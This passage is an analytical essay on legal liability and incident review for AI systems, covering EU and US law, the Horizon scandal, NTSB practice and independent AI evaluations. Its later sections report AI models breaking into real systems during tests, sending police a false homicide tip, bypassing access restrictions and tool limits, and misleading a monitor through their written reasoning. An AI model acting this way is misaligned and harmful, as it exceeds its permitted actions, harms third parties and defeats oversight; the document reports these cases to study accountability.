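The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a breach of them could probably trigger the presumption about safety rules.

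These provisions help a victim who knows little about the supply chain, since she needs to find only one liable company. If she can't identify one in the EU, she can ask a distributor to do so. The distributor becomes liable itself unless it names such a company, or its own supplier, within a month.

Many AI errors fall outside the directive, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data. The directive doesn't cover property or data used only for work. These limits exclude the refused bicycle payment, a discriminatory hiring decision and the school's bill for 160 chairs.

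A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. Victims could then bear the losses from unforeseeable errors of the kind that worried Matthias. Countries may drop this defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

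EU countries had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and five had made no known progress. An individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

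The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who claims that a clinic was careless therefore still depends mostly on national law.

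### Joint control of personal data

EU data-protection law covers some of the harm that the product directive misses, because people can claim for financial loss and distress from unlawful use of their data. Organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. Each organisation that is responsible for harm from the same processing owes the victim full compensation. An organisation that pays in full can then recover the others' shares from them.

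An organisation that shares control with others can be responsible for only part of what they do. In the 2019 *Fashion ID* case, a clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The EU's highest court held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later.

A 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA bears more directly on AI decisions. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud-detection vendor's score of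 91, although a single refused payment may be too minor for these rules to apply.

Regulators have also rejected attempts to blame the model. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had not understood the model well. The Dutch data-protection regulator held the authority responsible because it had chosen to use the system and act on its output.

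### Whether a software vendor is the employer's agent

California law applies a similar principle. Srinivasan notes that since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that another company was more at fault. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

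Such laws remove an excuse, but they don't determine whether a supplier is liable for its customer's decision. The main US case testing that question is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who suffers from anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers.

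US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday said that it only supplied software, but Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting applicants, and that it made no difference whether a person or a program did the rejecting.

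Lin gave the example of a vendor that sells employers a hiring tool it knows screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. The employers couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about it. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. The vendor is clearly to blame, so the gap would be only in legal liability, and treating the vendor as an agent closes it.

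Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends this theory against the objection that an agent must act under the principal's control. Employers can't inspect the rules inside Workday's software, but they can switch features off, override or audit results, or end the contract. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. This control is limited, but agency law already accepts something similar for professionals, whose clients can't direct their expert judgment.

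Chang would exempt vendors whose products don't influence the decision, such as a plain database of candidates. Software that only makes recommendations is a harder case. Chang would treat its vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, but not if they weigh them against other information. A vendor's liability would then depend on how its customers use the recommendations, which it may not be able to see. That would at least give vendors a reason to find out how often recruiters reject them.

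Chang also claims support from three "independent drafters": Lin, Mobley's lawyers and California's civil rights regulator, whose October 2025 rules count automated decisions made on an employer's behalf. Chang overstates the agreement, because the regulator finished its rules after Lin's order and the lawyers had strong reason to follow it.

Federal policy has moved the other way. In January 2025 the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In April President Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that disadvantage a protected group and don't require proof of intent. Mobley's remaining claims are of this kind. Chang argues convincingly that the agent theory survives, because neither step changed the statutory wording it rests on and private plaintiffs can still sue. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice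 Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which could affect laws such as AB 316. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal product liability law for AI in 2025.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim against Workday. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* her view that Workday would be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July a judge refused Workday permission to appeal immediately on the age claims.

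By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday asked Lin to split it into individual cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". It argued that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also said applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A comparison of rejection rates by age would be more useful, but Workday says the data handed over so far contain no ages.

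Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Mobley's lawyers also don't have the data from Workday's own bias tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The EU's product directive doesn't cover discrimination, but its evidence rules favour claimants more. Reed Smith warns companies that communications with in-house lawyers aren't privileged in many EU countries.

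### The UK's rule for self-driving cars

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may not legally drive itself until a company has taken responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is usually the carmaker or software developer. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. Regulators can fine it or suspend the car's authorisation, and withholding safety information from them or giving them false safety information can be a crime.

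While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives. That person must still take over when the car gives proper notice, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The protection covers only authorised cars, so it wouldn't have helped a test driver such as Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

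Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the carmaker, the software or a sensor was at fault.

Reed and colleagues note that the 2024 Act also requires the machine to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They suggest a similar test for other AI systems where nobody has agreed on better measures. That test would be much harder to apply to a team of software agents than to a car, because a human may never have done the same job in the same way.

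Outside road transport, the UK relies mostly on its general law of contract and negligence. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, consulted on a draft statement of how that law applies to harm from AI. The draft starts from the position that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be liable, so a claimant must find a person or company to sue. The statement is meant to clarify existing law and can't create new rights. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has begun to review the UK's 1987 product liability law, which leaves it unclear whether software is a product.

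### What contracts can shift

A contract can move the cost of an error from one firm to another, but PYMNTS cites lawyers who say it doesn't bind consumers or regulators. The EU's product directive explicitly prevents contract terms from limiting what a company owes a victim under the directive.

A liability cap can therefore bind two firms without limiting what the person harmed can claim from either. In a variation of the original example, all three firms are solvent and jointly liable, and the operator's contract caps what it can recover from the developer at 20. If the victim claims 100 from the operator, the operator recovers 30 from the integrator and 20 from the developer, and pays the remaining 50 although it was only 10 per cent at fault. If she claims from the developer instead, the developer recovers 40 from the other two and bears its full 60, so her choice of whom to sue shifts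 40 of the loss between the operator and the developer.

An indemnity can correct this, but it is worth only what the firm that gave it can pay. An operator with a full indemnity from an insolvent developer still bears the loss. A firm also can't transfer its regulatory duties by contract. A bank that outsources a job can make the supplier pay for mistakes, but the bank still has to answer to its regulator for them.

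The EU directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small company whose software it built into a product. This could save a start-up from ruin, though the injured person can still claim from either company.

Contracts can also pass duties from one organisation to the next. The UK's financial regulator requires banks to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers report serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to records. Reed and colleagues report that this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. They expect AI suppliers to resist making similar promises about agents, because agents' behaviour is hard to predict.

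### One responsible party or several

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators normally assume the responsible firm both understands the risks and can control them. In an AI supply chain, often no firm does both. Reed and colleagues would therefore divide duties according to each firm's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the operator primarily responsible.

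The case of the vendor that released an untested update overnight shows how this might work. The vendor created the risk, knew that it hadn't run the tests and could have run them. The bank knew nothing about the update, but it controlled the refusals and could have insisted on advance notice. The vendor should therefore have a duty to test and announce updates. The bank should have a duty to watch for sudden changes and suspend refusals. The underlying model's developer did nothing wrong and needs no new duty. This division is a much better match for what each firm could have done than making the bank liable for everything.

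One argument for making a single party responsible is that the customer whose card doesn't work needs a firm that can't send her to somebody else. Dividing liability by four criteria also gives the firms four ways to argue. The vendor can point out that the bank controlled the refusals, and the bank can reply that only the vendor knew about the update. If one firm knows it will have to pay, it can insure itself, set its prices accordingly and choose its suppliers carefully.

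Reed and colleagues make an observation that also supports strict liability, though they don't use it that way. Close monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, so a firm whose liability depends on knowledge may prefer not to look. If it must compensate victims either way, it has less reason to stay ignorant. (It may still worry about fines, which often depend on what it knew.)

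The party held responsible for an error may be too weak to influence the others. A small lender can't dictate terms to one of the few companies that dominate the market for AI models. The UK partly addresses this problem in finance, where the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier then has to assess its own resilience every year, test how it would cope with disruption and submit to review by regulators. These rules are meant to keep the financial system running, so they would do little for a customer whose bank wrongly refused a payment.

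The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with regulatory duties, while the best arguments for making a single party responsible concern the victim. A law can let the victim recover full compensation from one firm and then divide the cost among the firms according to what each did. The UK's insurance rule for self-driving cars and the EU's product directive both work roughly this way. This seems to be the best arrangement for most chains of companies.

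The firm that compensates an injured patient then faces a second dispute, with the firms that should share the cost. A small firm may not be able to afford that dispute, and it needs evidence that the others hold. The EU directive gives the patient a right to the developer's records but leaves claims between companies to national law. A pump maker that paid the compensation, for example, could therefore find it harder than the patient did to learn what went wrong.

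## How errors are reviewed when the parties hold the evidence

Suppose the pump maker has compensated the patient who received too much insulin and now wants the model's developer to share the cost. The pump maker first has to find out what the updated model, the pump and the nurse each did, but the developer and the clinic hold much of the evidence.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

The pump chose the dose in about a second, so nobody can describe the decision from memory. An investigator needs six kinds of record.

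| Evidence | Who holds it | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version | The developer | Whether the previous version would have chosen a safer dose |
| Inputs, such as glucose readings | The pump maker | Whether the model erred or a faulty sensor misled it |
| Instructions and limits | The pump maker (maximum dose) and the clinic (the patient's settings) | Whether somebody had allowed such a dose in advance |
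| Outputs | The developer (the dose recommended) and the pump maker (the dose delivered) | Whether the pump altered the recommendation |
| Human actions | The clinic | Whether the nurse saw the warning and had time to act |
| Times | All three, on separate clocks | Which event came first |

If the developer refuses access, the pump maker can still show that doses rose after the update, but it can't run the old version on the same readings. The developer can therefore keep blaming the sensor.

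Unsynchronised clocks can put the blame on the wrong party. Suppose the pump's log shows a warning at 14:02 and the clinic's notes show that the nurse checked the patient at 14:05. The nurse seems to have missed a warning that was already on the screen. But if the pump's clock was five minutes slow, the warning appeared at 14:07, after the check. When two clocks may be wrong by up to *e*₁ and *e*₂, the records settle the order of two events only if the recorded times differ by more than

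*e*₁ + *e*₂

If two parties' clocks are each accurate only to within two minutes, a three-minute gap between their records can't show which event happened first. Ordering the events in a payment that takes 200 milliseconds requires far more accurate clocks, which is why brokers that report to the US market audit trail must generally keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of official time.

Investigators can also rerun an AI model. Anthropic did this after finding that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It restarted the models from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence they saw to test whether they would act differently. One research model had stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. The original record alone would have made that model look safer than it was. Outsiders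 can repeat this experiment only if the developer has kept the model version and is willing to share it.

Asking the model why it acted is a poor substitute for the evidence the parties hold. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Anthropic's first report, on 30 July 2026, said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as their written reasoning stated. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said.

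*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the data loggers used in robotics to flight recorders. After a plane crash, an independent investigator takes the recorder, but an AI company usually keeps its own logs.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office scandal involved ordinary accounting software rather than AI. From 1999 the Post Office installed the software, called Horizon, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, while the technology company Fujitsu supplied Horizon and held its detailed records. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to repay it and often prosecuted them itself. It was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

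Sub-postmasters could see some of their branch's transactions, but not the full audit records or Fujitsu's log of known errors. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for Fujitsu's records and received only some of them. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known about bugs in Horizon and had failed to mention them in court statements. Misra and the others convicted did not see this advice until 2020.

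In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to carry out a review. A year later the firm reported that two bugs had affected 76 branches. The accountants then asked for the Post Office's internal files on prosecutions. The Post Office refused, and in 2015 it ended their contract.

A lawsuit by 555 claimants eventually forced the Post Office to disclose more. At first the Post Office dismissed the log of known errors as irrelevant and argued that Fujitsu controlled the log. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024.

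Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, he wrote that about 1,000 people had been convicted on the basis of Horizon data and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

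Two organisations that share control of a system may not expose each other's mistakes, because the same failure can harm both. The Post Office and Fujitsu both stood to lose if Horizon proved unreliable, so neither had much reason to help the accused. An AI developer and its biggest customer could easily be in the same position.

### How US crash investigators use companies' expertise

The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, also depends on companies that may be at fault, because they understand their products best. Under its party system, it invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to help collect the facts. A party can't send lawyers or insurers to represent it, and it must agree not to release information about the investigation without permission. Parties may submit their own view of the cause, but NTSB staff do the analysis and board members vote on the conclusion.

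Tesla lost its place in one such investigation. In March 2018 a Model X using Tesla's Autopilot hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. The NTSB needed Tesla's help to decode the car's data. While the investigation was under way, Tesla published some of the data, including that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash, and blamed Huang for not paying attention. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party in April. (Tesla said that it had chosen to leave.)

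In 2020 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered Huang's car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. Huang had not responded, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's early account had not mentioned that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane.

RAND researchers warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that parties facing large lawsuits have interests beyond preventing the next accident, so their analysis may be unreliable.

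Reviewers of AI incidents could adopt several of these rules by contract. Companies could explain their systems without helping to write the conclusions, and could agree not to publish selected facts early. A review could also include the developer, the integrator and the operator, because each has a reason to point out what the others omit when their interests conflict. This fails when they all want the same answer, as Horizon shows, so the people harmed should be able to send an expert too. In aviation, pilots' unions often take part as parties.

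Other features depend on the NTSB's legal powers. It can subpoena records, inspect premises and choose which accidents to investigate. The NTSB could remove Tesla from an investigation and still demand its data, whereas a review that an AI company invited can end if the company stops cooperating with the reviewer. A company can also delete a log or retire a model within days, while a wrecked car remains available to inspect, so an AI investigator would need the further power to order every company involved, early on, to preserve its logs and model versions.

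### What Anthropic found in its own logs

Most reviews of AI incidents begin with the company's own search. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. Claude sent a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

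Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, two days before it published a report. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

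Anthropic noticed 72 days after the tip, and the warning to the police came nine days later. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened the delay by at most those nine days, so better monitoring would have helped much more.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report of 9 October, describes three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified the government agencies involved but didn't name any organisation, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but withholding the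 names prevents outsiders from checking how small the impact was. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

A company can also miss incidents when it searches honestly. Before its July report on the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. But using a model to check other models has limits. When Anthropic tested a different monitor on the most serious break-in, the attacking model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

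Divided control contributed to the break-ins. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It now asks such partners to confirm before each test that the model is isolated, and to monitor it in real time.

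In another case, the tester, the UK AI Security Institute, found the problem. It reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October alongside an independent report, so readers could compare the two.

### Reviewers who come by invitation

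The three outside reviewers of the attack on Hugging Face had access to the evidence but little time to read it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If the three had split the messages between them and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each.

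Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR was estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not investigating an error, but the terms of its access would matter just as much in an incident review.

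Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this information could help other developers progress faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points where a second opinion would be most useful.

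Despite the redactions, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The terms for reviewers had also improved since an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under that older agreement for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal risk report, although Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted their review.

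Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. A reviewer that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, even if it is unpaid. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A repeatable test would let a second team check the first team's results, which it couldn't do with redacted evidence.

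### What governments can demand

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it reportedly demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

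The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands, so a company can't withhold a document merely because a competitor would find it useful. But the agency looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could decide that a company misled its customers without working out why a model misbehaved. It also normally keeps the documents it collects confidential.

EU law requires companies to report some incidents without being asked. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report to national authorities within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died, and sooner for the most widespread harm. An operator that discovers such an incident must tell the provider immediately. The provider must then investigate, and must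 inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so these duties will have little effect before December 2027.

"Serious" covers harms such as death, major property damage and breaches of fundamental-rights law, so the false tip in Philadelphia probably wouldn't have qualified.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts could warn other developers about a fault before their own models repeat it. However, The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

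### Which kind of review to use

| | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Everything the company holds, but little from other firms | None | Days, if the company notices; 81 days for the Philadelphia tip |
| Commissioned review | Whatever the company agrees to show | Partial: the reviewer draws the conclusions, but the company sets the terms | Weeks or months; about six weeks for the attack on Hugging Face |
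| Compulsory investigation | Records from every organisation within the investigator's legal reach | High, if the investigator has secure public funding | Often years; 20 months for the Tempe crash |

Companies have to report first because nobody else can act quickly enough to warn the people affected. A commissioned review works for questions that need weeks of expert work inside one company, as long as the company wants an answer. When people have died, or when companies blame each other, only an investigator with legal powers can be sure of getting both sides' records.

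Those powers don't help if the investigator answers to a party under investigation. The Pentagon could order its own staff to explain the Minab strike, but it still hasn't published its findings. A slow investigation may also finish after the developer has replaced the model several times, so the NTSB's practice of publishing preliminary facts within weeks would be worth copying.

### Trade secrets, security and self-incrimination

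Companies have fair reasons to keep some evidence private. A description of how a model was trained, for example, could save a competitor months of work. But investigators can examine confidential evidence without publishing it. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Bagave and colleagues mention a similar idea, "opaque transparency", which means presenting insights from confidential material without disclosing all of it.

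When Anthropic was under review, it decided what stayed secret. A regulator could instead read the full report and rule on each redaction after hearing the company's objections. The NTSB can already publish a company's trade secrets if safety requires it, after giving the company notice.

Security is a stronger reason to delay publishing a report than to withhold it permanently. If a report describes a flaw that attackers could use, the company can tell the affected organisations first and publish the details once they have fixed it. Collecting sensitive logs in one place would also create a target for hackers. Instead, the company can keep the logs itself and send an outside body only a cryptographic hash each night, a short code computed from the day's records. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but changing one character of the log would change the hash, so investigators who obtain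 the log later can check whether anyone has edited it since. They can't tell whether it was complete to begin with, so somebody also has to test the system that writes it. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

Companies may also fear that honest records will be used against them. In the United States, the right against self-incrimination belongs to people, not corporations, so a company can't use it to withhold its logs. Under EU competition law, a company can decline to admit wrongdoing but must still hand over existing documents. Individual engineers have the right to stay silent, and they may be the only ones who know why somebody skipped a test.

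Aviation reduces this fear without hiding the facts. US law bars the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident from lawsuits for damages, though victims can use the factual evidence its staff collected. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to NASA's confidential scheme. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for companies that report incidents promptly, without limiting victims' right to compensation.

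Witnesses sometimes testify without immunity. Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer, wanted an assurance that prosecutors wouldn't use his evidence to the Horizon inquiry against him. Williams declined to ask the Attorney General for one, but Jenkins still testified for four days.
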